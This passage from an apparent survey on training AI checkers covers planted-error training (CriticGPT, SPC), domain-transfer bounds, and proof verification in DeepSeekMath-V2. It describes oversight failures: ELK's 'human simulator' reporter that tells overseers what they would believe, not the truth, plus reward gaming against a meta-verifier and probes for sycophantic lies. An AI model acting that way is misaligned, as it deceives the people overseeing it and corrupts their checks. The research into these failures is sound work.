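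The results do not show how much of the advantage comes from Lean. The second checker trained on PRM800K, which contains solutions to problems with final answers, so it had never trained on proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that they did not train a checker on the same proofs with labels from a model. The practical gain was modest. When the Lean-trained checker picked one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice.

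A further control trained the same model to solve problems instead of checking proofs. Its success rate on validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at judging proofs. If checking a proof only meant solving the problem again, the model's judgments should have improved too.

### CriticGPT

When no one can express a piece of work formally, formal labels aren't available, but developers can still train a checker on planted errors. Planting an error requires only a piece of correct work and someone who can introduce a mistake into it. For example, a company could take a finished design document, change the order of two operations so that a crash loses data, and train its reviewer to find the change.

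*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

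The known bug mainly made the rankings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more often when they had a specific bug to look for. Critics trained without altered programs did worse on both inserted and natural bugs.

Raters preferred model critiques to those of paid reviewers more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. A human rater had already caught these natural bugs, which were easier to find and less severe than the inserted ones. Neither set represents the bugs that reviewers overlook in ordinary work.

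CriticGPT also reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false claims than the model alone.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to such answers 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and a confident critique may persuade a reviewer. On difficult programming-contest problems, where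 tests showed which programs were correct, an early version did not significantly help people choose between a passing and a failing program.

### An experiment with ProofWiki

In a small study published on a personal website, a developer had GPT-4.1 insert subtle flaws into 2,000 mathematical proofs from ProofWiki, an online collection. The developer then used reinforcement learning to train o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that is better at mathematics than GPT-4.1, to state its confidence that a proof was correct. If this works, a weaker model can supply training data for a stronger checker, since adding a mistake is easier than finding one.

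The test compared the checker's marks with expert grades for AI-written solutions to the 2025 United States and international math olympiads (USAMO and IMO). Each contest has six problems, and the developer converted the checker's confidence into a mark from 0 to 7 for each solution. On the USAMO, training cut the checker's average error in a system's total score out of 42 by 46%, to 5.91 points, which was a smaller error than that of OpenAI's larger o3 model. On the IMO, the trained checker beat the untrained one but not o3.

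A checker that was too generous can reduce this error just by becoming stricter. Best-of-N is a better test, because uniform strictness leaves the ranking unchanged. When the trained checker chose among four solutions to each problem, USAMO scores rose by 32% for o3 and 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores fell when the untrained o4-mini chose. This suggests that the checker had learned to tell better proofs from worse ones, though it could have relied partly on their style. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports gains from training a judge on graded proofs. It suggests that the judge had learned to spot signs such as missing justifications, and to give better-calibrated scores, more than to follow the mathematics.

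On its own, the training reward favors extreme scores over calibrated ones. It is 1 minus the gap between the model's score and the proof's true label, which is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is flawed. If a model assigns a proof a 70% chance of being correct, its expected reward is 0.58 for a score of 70% and 0.70 for a score of 100%.

Three open models did not repeat the success. Qwen 3 30B's grading error on the USAMO fell by only 1.8%, and Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B also improved little. Yet all three had learned the training task. Qwen 3 8B's reward on held-out ProofWiki proofs rose by 23%, compared with 13% for o4-mini. Learning to find planted errors therefore did not guarantee better grading of natural ones. The open models were also trained differently and for only 55 updates, so their weaker results may have several causes.

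The trained o4-mini graded stronger systems less accurately than weaker ones, perhaps because the stronger systems' mistakes were harder to see. It also graded solutions from OpenAI's o-series too generously, especially its own. The study used few problems, so it is weak evidence about the size of any effect.

### Planted and natural errors

The mismatch between planted and natural errors is an old problem in software. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, a 2022 study, describes detectors that were over 90% accurate on programs with inserted bugs, but right in fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software. The rarity of real bugs can by itself cause much of this kind of drop. If a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of sound functions, 90% of its warnings are right when half the functions have bugs, but 8% are right when one in a hundred does. The study's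 remedy is to train on inserted bugs first and then on real ones.

The most direct recent test, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, holds the kind of error nearly constant. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. The researchers then cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained model continue. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

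| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors were individually realistic. For multiplication, the program that planted them could reproduce at least 95% of each model's own errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its form. Context may matter because a planted error usually falls where the model would have calculated correctly, so the text conflicts with the model's own prediction, whereas a natural error matches it. Even when the models recognised an error, they often repeated it in the correction.

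In this experiment, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters judged the kinds of mistakes they typically make themselves. A separate checker would not share all of an author's misconceptions, so it should lose less. The loss could still be large when the checker and author come from the same model family, which may be why o4-mini overrated its own proofs.

Larger systems also catch planted errors more easily than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, a 2026 study of a checker for database queries, inserted eight kinds of error into correct answers. Checks that relied on a model's judgement withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. The full scoring system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the query-writing model produced itself. Part of the 70% to 90% reflects caution, because the system withheld over a third of the answers before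 they were altered.

Training on planted errors can nonetheless help a checker find natural ones. In *SPC* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B against each other. One rewrites a correct step to contain a hidden mistake, and the other tries to detect it. A rewritten step counts as wrong only if a solver that succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step never succeeds from the new one. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one.

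The critic was first trained on natural errors labelled by humans, and two rounds of the game then improved it further. Its average accuracy on correct and incorrect steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 54.9% to 60.5% on DeltaBench, a set of long solutions by reasoning models. But on DeltaBench the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, and the average rose because it wrongly rejected far fewer correct steps. The error-writer also had to win often enough. When it won only 13.2% of games against the newest critic, training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Training on games against an earlier critic, of which the error-writer won 32.5%, avoided this decline.

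In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result. They had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into olympiad solutions so that each would lose a chosen number of marks. Two experts graded a sample of 50, and about 83% of the grades were within one mark of the intended one. Ospanov and colleagues then trained two Qwen3.5 models on such solutions and measured how closely the models' grades matched the true ones, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences most.

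| Model | With solution and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before → after | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before → after | 0.36 → 0.47 | −0.11 → 0.06 |

Without a reference, the models remained close to chance even on planted errors. Before training, the larger model gave 3.4 marks too few on average. Training nearly removed that bias, but the model had mostly learned how many marks solutions typically receive and little about which ones deserved more. These models answered without a reasoning phase, which may partly explain why their results differ from o4-mini's.

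### Making planted errors more realistic

Models asked to insert a mistake often produce an obvious one. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, gives examples such as misunderstanding absolute value or taking a price from the wrong range. Wu and colleagues found that models' output sometimes identified the inserted error. If the model that inserts mistakes edits only the flawed examples, a checker might also learn to recognise that model's wording. To guard against this, a developer can have the same model rephrase a sentence in each correct example without changing its meaning.

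Other projects collect natural errors instead. *ProofVerifier* (2026) notes that reference solutions provide correct proofs but none of the varied incorrect ones a checker needs, so it gathers attempts from several models, problem sources and ways of generating proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also trains its checker on scored proofs that a model wrote. These methods need someone or something to judge each attempt, a step that planting errors avoids.

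An editor's choice of errors also limits what the checker learns. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. Seven of the errors were missed by every system. Nobody knows how well such results carry over to authors' own errors.

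Omissions matter in design documents because a team can forget to plan for a failed data centre or a tenfold rise in traffic. A company can imitate some of these omissions by deleting the paragraph that covers the problem. But the deletion may leave traces that a real oversight would not, such as a later reference to a backup site that the document no longer describes. The original document may also contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and training would then punish the reviewer for reporting them. Past designs whose faults later caused failures are a better source of natural errors. There are few of them, but the company could use them in a second stage of training, after the planted errors.

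## What training labels leave undecided about new domains

Even if the company trains its code reviewer on every patch it can label, and the reviewer then agrees with the hidden tests on thousands of new patches without a mistake, the company still knows little about how the reviewer will judge design documents. The labels cannot distinguish between rules that give the same verdict on every patch, and those rules might judge design documents differently.

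### Rival rules for the same patches

Any of these rules could explain a perfect record:

- Accept work that is correct.
- Accept work that looks like textbook work, with a conventional structure and familiar techniques.
- Accept work that the people who wrote the tests would accept.

Adding more patches can eliminate a rule only if the rule misjudges some of them. If the textbook rule misjudges 2% of patches, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of exposing it. If working patches at this company always look conventional and faulty ones never do, no number of patches will expose the rule.

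The rule about the test writers is harder to eliminate, because it matches the label even when a weak test passes a faulty patch. In those cases, training favours it over the correctness rule.

Design documents separate all three rules:

| Design document | Correct? | Looks like textbook work? | Test writers would accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard payment system in which two components both retry failed payments, so an outage causes double charges that nobody on the team foresees | No | Yes | Yes |
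| A system that keeps all its data in memory, which is unusual but safe because it can rebuild the data from another source | Yes | No | Yes |
| A conventional system without the nightly backup that the team always demands, because the storage provider already keeps copies | Yes | Yes | No |

The same thing happens in experiments on much simpler checkers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model computes while reading a statement, and uses it to predict whether the statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind.

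Probes trained on the same labels but taken from different layers performed differently on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. A rule such as "this city belongs to this country" would produce that pattern, because it matches the truth in every training statement and gives the wrong answer for every negated one. Probes from the middle layers handled both negated and non-negated statements.

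Adding a second kind of training example can keep a checker from relying on a misleading pattern. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on "larger than" statements about numbers. On "smaller than" statements, the probes were 7% accurate for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate for a 70-billion-parameter one. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0%, because the link between number words and truth is reversed in the second set. Probes trained on both kinds of statement could not rely on that link, and they were 97% accurate at a different task, judging Spanish–English translations.

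A checker that has learned the wrong rule can still pass a test on a new subject. In a small experiment, *Rift* (2026) trained probes to tell a model's lies from its honest answers, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject was perfect on the other two. But the answers had the same format in all three subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the answers' surface structure rather than anything specific to deception.

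### A reporter and a simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why a wrong rule could remain after training even when a model has the information needed for the right one. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what a security camera will show. If the plan lets a thief tamper with the camera, the predicted video looks normal, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly.

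The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to supply the right answers. Two reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

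As long as people are right about every training example, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. When a plan would fool people into thinking the diamond is safe, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the human simulator fits the labels better.

The code reviewer could fail in the same way. Its underlying language model may well represent the fact that two layers of retries can charge a customer twice. But if training has taught the reviewer to predict what the test writers would accept, it will still approve the payment design. Using a model that represents more facts would not fix this, because the reviewer does not base its verdict on them.

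Hidden tests provide better labels than human opinions, since a test can fail a patch that every reader would approve. Christiano and colleagues argue that such ground truth would help but would not be enough. They imagine a trusted person who operates the security system, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some of these labels wrong, but one that simulates an ideal viewer, who checks for every trick a person could devise, would get them all right. This second reporter would fail later, when an AI system used a trick that no person would understand.

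For patches, the equivalent rule is "the patch would pass every test our engineers would think of". This rule fits the results of every test the engineers wrote. On design documents, it misses any problem outside their experience.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they considered a method insufficient if they could describe one plausible way it could fail. They did not estimate how often such failures would happen, and they thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

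### Whether training favours the intended rule

The main reply to the argument is that, among the rules that fit the labels, training tends to find ones that are simple or that reuse something the model already computes. The intended rule may be both. A direct translator has to locate only a few concepts inside the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. The translator may also be faster, because the predictor has already computed what is happening.

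Christiano and colleagues set out these points themselves and give a counterexample to each. The human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, but the translator's grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room takes a long translation. The translator could also become slower than the simulator if the predictor is huge and the training questions require only easy human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues think speed is the more promising basis for a solution, since well-chosen hard training questions might still make the translator faster. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

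Other researchers proposed ways to detect the simulator, for example by checking whether a reporter's computations make it easier to predict human answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* replies that training could produce a scrambled simulator, which would pass this check because its computations would not help predict those answers.

Judging correctness is not clearly the simplest rule for the code reviewer to learn, since recognising a conventional style is easier than working out whether a system will lose data. A language model that has read millions of code reviews has also practised predicting what a human reviewer would write, so that rule may be "already present" too.

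There is some direct evidence that models represent the truth separately from what they output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes.

Even if a general rule is available, training on labels from one domain may not find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 AUROC, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one a user prefers. A single probe trained on all the data did well in every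 domain, so a suitable rule existed.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports that training on three datasets together raised the AUROC on an unseen dataset by 23 to 42 points in three modern models. The gain was at most 5.2 points in the older GPT-2 models, which suggests that varied training data helps only if the model has a general representation to find.

These results are encouraging for a company that can label several kinds of work, but they come mostly from short statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes were reliable mainly when a model only had to recall facts. Transfer weakened when the model had to compute and store intermediate results, such as a count of the German cities in a list, as it must do many times to judge a design document.

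### A bound for a changed domain

Learning theory can state what transfer requires without assuming anything about how a model represents truth. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain, which supplies the training labels, and a target domain, where the developer will use the classifier. For the reviewer, these are patches and design documents. For every rule h in a class of rules,

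target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of patches that h misjudges, which the company can measure with its tests.

Two rules in the class may disagree on one share of patches and a different share of design documents. The divergence term, ½d, is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of rules in the class.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint rule, which is the rule in the class with the lowest such sum.

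The bound holds because h can be wrong on a design document only where the best joint rule is wrong or where h disagrees with that rule. h and the rule disagree on design documents at most ½d more often than on patches, and they disagree on a patch only where one of them is wrong. So h's error rate on design documents is at most the sum of the rule's error rate on design documents, both error rates on patches, and ½d. For example, if h misjudges 5% of patches, the best joint rule misjudges 1% of patches and 3% of design documents, and ½d is 0.10, then h misjudges at most 19% of design documents.

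A developer can estimate the divergence without labels, because it depends only on whether rules agree with each other. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The easier that is, the larger the divergence. (With a finite sample, the bound has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

The divergence d is larger when rules that give the same verdicts on patches, like the rival rules at the start of this section, can differ more on designs. Any competent model can tell a patch from a design document, and a large neural network can also represent two rules that agree on every patch and disagree on every design. In that case ½d is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100% or more and guarantees nothing.

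The company could reduce the divergence by restricting the reviewer to features that patches and designs share, such as whether the author considers what happens when a component fails. But there may be no rule using only those features that judges both kinds of work well, in which case λ rises.

The company cannot estimate λ without verdicts on designs, because λ includes an error rate on designs. In the extreme case where the class contains only the reviewer's own rule, which is perfect on patches, λ is that rule's error rate on designs. It is 0 if the rule accepts every sound design and rejects every faulty one, and 1 if it does the reverse. The documents could be identical in both cases, so the company cannot work out which case it is in from unlabelled documents, however many it has.

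Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that some rule does well in both domains. This assumption is reasonable for one of their examples, adapting a spam filter to a new user, because people mostly agree on what spam is. It is much stronger for patches and designs.

A few labelled designs would help. Ben-David and colleagues also study training that minimises

α × error on labelled target cases + (1 − α) × error on source cases

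The true value of this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 0.4, raising α from 0 to 0.75 reduces the maximum difference from 0.4 to 0.1. But a high α makes training depend heavily on a handful of examples. In experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate weights worked better than using one domain alone or counting every example equally.

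### VeriBound

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, set out to explain why checkers trained on formal logic and proofs, such as FoVer's, improve on informal tasks. Their bound is PAC-Bayesian, which means that it covers a distribution Q over possible checkers, chosen after training, and compares it with a distribution P fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error ≤ average training error + Δ + D + 2DL + √[(KL(Q ‖ P) + log(4√m / δ)) / 2m] + 2R

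The terms have these meanings:

- Δ is the share of training steps that the formal tool labels wrongly.
- D is the total variation distance between training steps and test steps. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of steps.
- L measures how sharply a checker's score can change between similar steps.
- m is the number of training steps, and KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far training moved the distribution over checkers.
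- R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the class of checkers can fit random labels.

The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that P does not depend on the training data, and that the steps are independent draws from one distribution. Steps from the same solution are not independent. The theorem also assumes that the formal tool's labels change smoothly with a numerical representation of each step, although swapping one symbol can turn a valid step into an invalid one.

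More training data can shrink only the last two terms, so Rahman and Alsharari's sample-size theorem applies only if the developer can tolerate a gap between training and test error larger than Δ + D + 2DL.

That condition fails in the case the theorem is meant to explain. FoVer's training steps are formulas and Isabelle proofs, while its test solutions are in ordinary language. If no step can occur in both, D is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. FoVer's gains on informal tasks show that transfer can happen anyway, for reasons the theorem does not capture.

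The theorem also depends on an unstated assumption. D compares the steps in the two domains but not their correct labels, and the proof works only if a given step has the same correct label in both. If the steps are identical but every label is reversed, D is 0 and the theorem implies that a perfect checker will stay perfect, when it will be wrong every time. The λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers this possibility. FoVer had a milder version of this problem, in which its checker marked down harmless rounding that a human grader would accept.

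Rahman and Alsharari's figures don't support their claim that their bounds are tight. They report an average accuracy of 78.6% on ProcessBench against a guaranteed minimum of 76.3%, but elsewhere they report that the bound is on average 1.9 times the observed error. They give a bound of 0.252 at D = 0.30, but D is one of the terms added to get the bound, so the bound cannot be below 0.30. They also report that leaving out the D term widens the gap between bound and error from 2.3 to 3.7 points, but removing a positive term from an upper bound lowers it, which should narrow the gap. These numbers can't all come from the theorem, so they don't show that the bound is tight enough to guide a developer.

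### When correct work becomes rarer

A checker can keep all its skill in a new domain and still become unreliable if correct work is rarer there, just as most of a bug detector's warnings are false when bugs are rare. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work, on patches and designs alike. If a share π of the work is correct, the share of its acceptances that are right is

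0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

If half of the patches are correct, 90% of those the reviewer accepts are correct. If only 5% of the designs are sound, the same error rates mean that about 32% of the accepted designs are sound. To raise that to 90%, the reviewer would have to accept only about 0.5% of unsound designs.

The reviewer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a bound on the error rate would give no warning. Rejecting every design would lower the error rate to 5% but would be useless.

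Scores need the same correction. If the reviewer learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a patch is correct. When only 5% of patches are correct, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 0.32.

To make this correction, the company needs to know π, the share of its designs that are sound. It could try to estimate π from the reviewer's acceptance rate, which should be 0.1 + 0.8π. An acceptance rate of 14% would then mean that 5% of designs are sound. But this calculation assumes that the reviewer's 90% and 10% rates still hold for designs. The acceptance rate would also be 14% if none of the designs were sound and the reviewer accepted 14% of unsound ones.

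## Measured transfer to harder problems and other subjects

The company cannot measure how often its reviewer misjudges design documents unless it has correct verdicts for some of them. Researchers therefore test transfer on tasks that have an answer key. They train a checker on one set of tasks and test it on another, using the second set's answer key only to score the checker's verdicts. Some experiments use harder problems in the same subject, while others change the subject. A harder problem usually takes more steps of a familiar kind, but a new subject can require different facts and different standards of argument.

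### Training on easy problems

Early work asked whether models could learn to solve hard problems from easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave Llama-2-70B training questions that were easier than the test questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. They compared three accuracies on the hard questions:

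supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Training on easy questions usually achieved between 70% and 100% of the gain from training on hard ones, on questions that ranged from third-grade to college-level science. This ratio can be high even when the gain is small. If the untrained model scores 50%, and training raises that to 55% with hard questions and 54% with easy ones, the ratio is 80% but easy training added only four points. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. They also saw signs of a decline when the gap in difficulty was large.

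These models answered questions, but one of the training methods works like a checker. A linear probe scores each answer option together with the question, and the highest-scoring option becomes the answer. This method gave similar results.

Burns and colleagues studied a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where a strong model trains on unreliable labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for a person supervising a system more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues also measured the share of a gap recovered, but they measured the gap from the weak model's accuracy. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on weak ones, then the weak labels recover half the gap. But if the strong model scored 68% before any training, the weak labels added only two points. Hase and colleagues used the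 untrained model as their baseline for this reason.

According to a later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), this approach is limited because the strong model's error depends on how accurate and well calibrated the weak model is, and because too much training makes the strong model fit the weak model's mistakes.

More recent results on easy training data are less encouraging for solvers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that models trained on easier problems do not consistently improve on harder ones, nor do models trained on harder problems consistently improve on easier ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest of five levels scored 97.5% on that level and 32.5% on the hardest. Any model does worse on harder problems, so the drop alone is little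 evidence against training on easy ones. However, models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level than models trained on the other three.

Checkers might handle harder problems better than generators do, since judging a solution is often easier than finding one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) tested this on the MATH dataset, which has five levels of difficulty. They trained both generators and checkers on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all five.

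The checkers selected answers by weighted voting, which adds the scores of the candidates that give the same answer. Suppose three candidates answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The totals are 0.7 and 1.7, so 15 wins, although a plain majority vote would choose 12.

Weighted voting beat majority voting, including on levels 4 and 5. Using weighted voting over 1,024 candidates per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems. Generators of that size trained on easy problems solved at most 46.0% with majority voting, though with only 256 candidates. A checker trained on easy problems can also provide rewards on hard problems that have no answer key. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with such rewards solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 31.4% for the best model of that size that imitated solutions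 from all five levels.

Levels 3 and 4 of one dataset are close in difficulty, and larger jumps cause more trouble. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that checkers trained on GSM8K or MATH become less accurate on problems at the level of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. It also notes that accuracy can fall when a different model writes the solutions, because models differ in the number and layout of the steps they write. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so an experiment that varies difficulty can also change the style of the solutions.

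### Olympiad problems and newer models

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested a larger jump in difficulty with Qwen3 generators of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their checker has only about 2 million parameters and reads the generator's hidden states, the numbers the generator computed as it finished each step, rather than the text of the solution. Li and Zhu trained it on solutions to either GSM8K or MATH problems, then tested it without further training on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The main change is in difficulty, though they describe it as transfer across mathematical domains.

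With eight candidates per problem, the hidden-state checker beat a 55-million-parameter text checker trained on the same source problems at all four generator sizes. It also came close to a 7-billion-parameter checker built for mathematics. Even training directly on OlympiadBench did not help much. The hidden-state checker then reached 41.6% with the smallest generator and 53.1% with the largest, while the best simple rules, such as choosing the solution to which the generator gave the highest probability, reached 40.0% and 52.5%.

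Li and Zhu picked the best simple rule for each generator after seeing the results, which favours the rules. Even allowing for that, the checker's advantage was only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so good transfer would be hard to detect. On MATH problems, one of the two training sources, its AUROC among solutions to the same problem was only 0.54 to 0.60. All the checkers also missed much of the possible gain, because in many groups of eight solutions they picked a wrong one when a correct one was available. The method also needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, so in this form it could not check a design document written by a person.

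When models check proofs, the main difficulty is catching errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) prompted general models to check contest and university-level proofs without training them for the task. Strong and weak models accepted correct proofs at nearly the same rate, but differed widely in how many faulty proofs they caught. On 300 olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct ones, and its combined score implies that it caught about 68% of the faulty ones.

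Huang and colleagues address this by checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check finds an error. If one check finds a subtle error 30% of the time, eight independent checks will find it at least once 94% of the time, but a majority of them will find it only 6% of the time. The drawback is more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of correct proofs, eight checks will reject 15% of them.

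The best version also splits the proof into ever smaller parts. With it, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of faulty proofs and accepted 86% of correct ones. Huang and colleagues then examined proofs that experts had marked correct but the models had rejected. In nine of 20 such rejections, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts missed. Another nine concerned minor faults, and two were unfounded. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were unfounded. Expert grades can therefore understate a strong checker's accuracy on hard proofs, and a checker trained on those grades would learn to miss the same errors as the experts.

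### Repeated checks as labels in DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, describes a way to keep training a checker as proofs get harder. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write and revise the proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal flaw.

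The checker reads a problem and a proof but no reference solution. It describes any flaws it finds and then gives a score. If its response has the required format, the checker earns a score reward of 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's, the same rule as in the ProofWiki experiment.

Under this reward, a checker that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the flaw it describes does not exist. To discourage this, experts also graded the checker's written analyses, and the developers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It judges whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The checker's reward then became

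reward = score reward × meta-verifier's grade

If the expert and the checker both score a proof 0 but the meta-verifier scores the checker's analysis 0.5, the reward is 0.5 instead of 1. On held-out proofs, the average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the checker's scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced these grades and was also used to calculate the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the checker learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly.

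The developers next used the checker to train a proof writer, which also had to assess its own work. The writer earns

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-score × quality of its self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it correctly explains the flaws and gives the proof a score of 0, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to grade its proofs. The developers eventually replaced the experts' grades with an automatic procedure:

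1. The checker analyses the proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model judges m times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score survive this test, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the label is 1.
5. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, so the link to experts in those rounds was indirect, through models that had learned from grades on earlier proofs and analyses. The developers say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure. The procedure resembles weak-to-strong training, except that the model produces the labels it later learns from.

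Labels for flawed proofs have better support than labels for correct ones. A proof gets a low score when several analyses report a flaw and further checks confirm it, and confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one. A score of 1 means only that no objection survived. If each check has an independent 5% chance of catching an error, 64 checks will catch it 96% of the time. But if the model consistently treats an invalid step as valid, no number of checks will expose the error. The proof is then labelled correct, and the checker learns to accept the same mistake elsewhere, just as a code reviewer learns to accept faults that no test covers.

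Experts graded the system's final proofs on three competitions. It solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 automatic checks, and when the system failed, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This suggests that the checker still broadly agreed with experts at that level. But the three competitions had only 24 problems in total. The developers also do not report how a checker trained on expert grades alone would have done, so the effect of the automatic labels is unknown.

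### Moving to another subject

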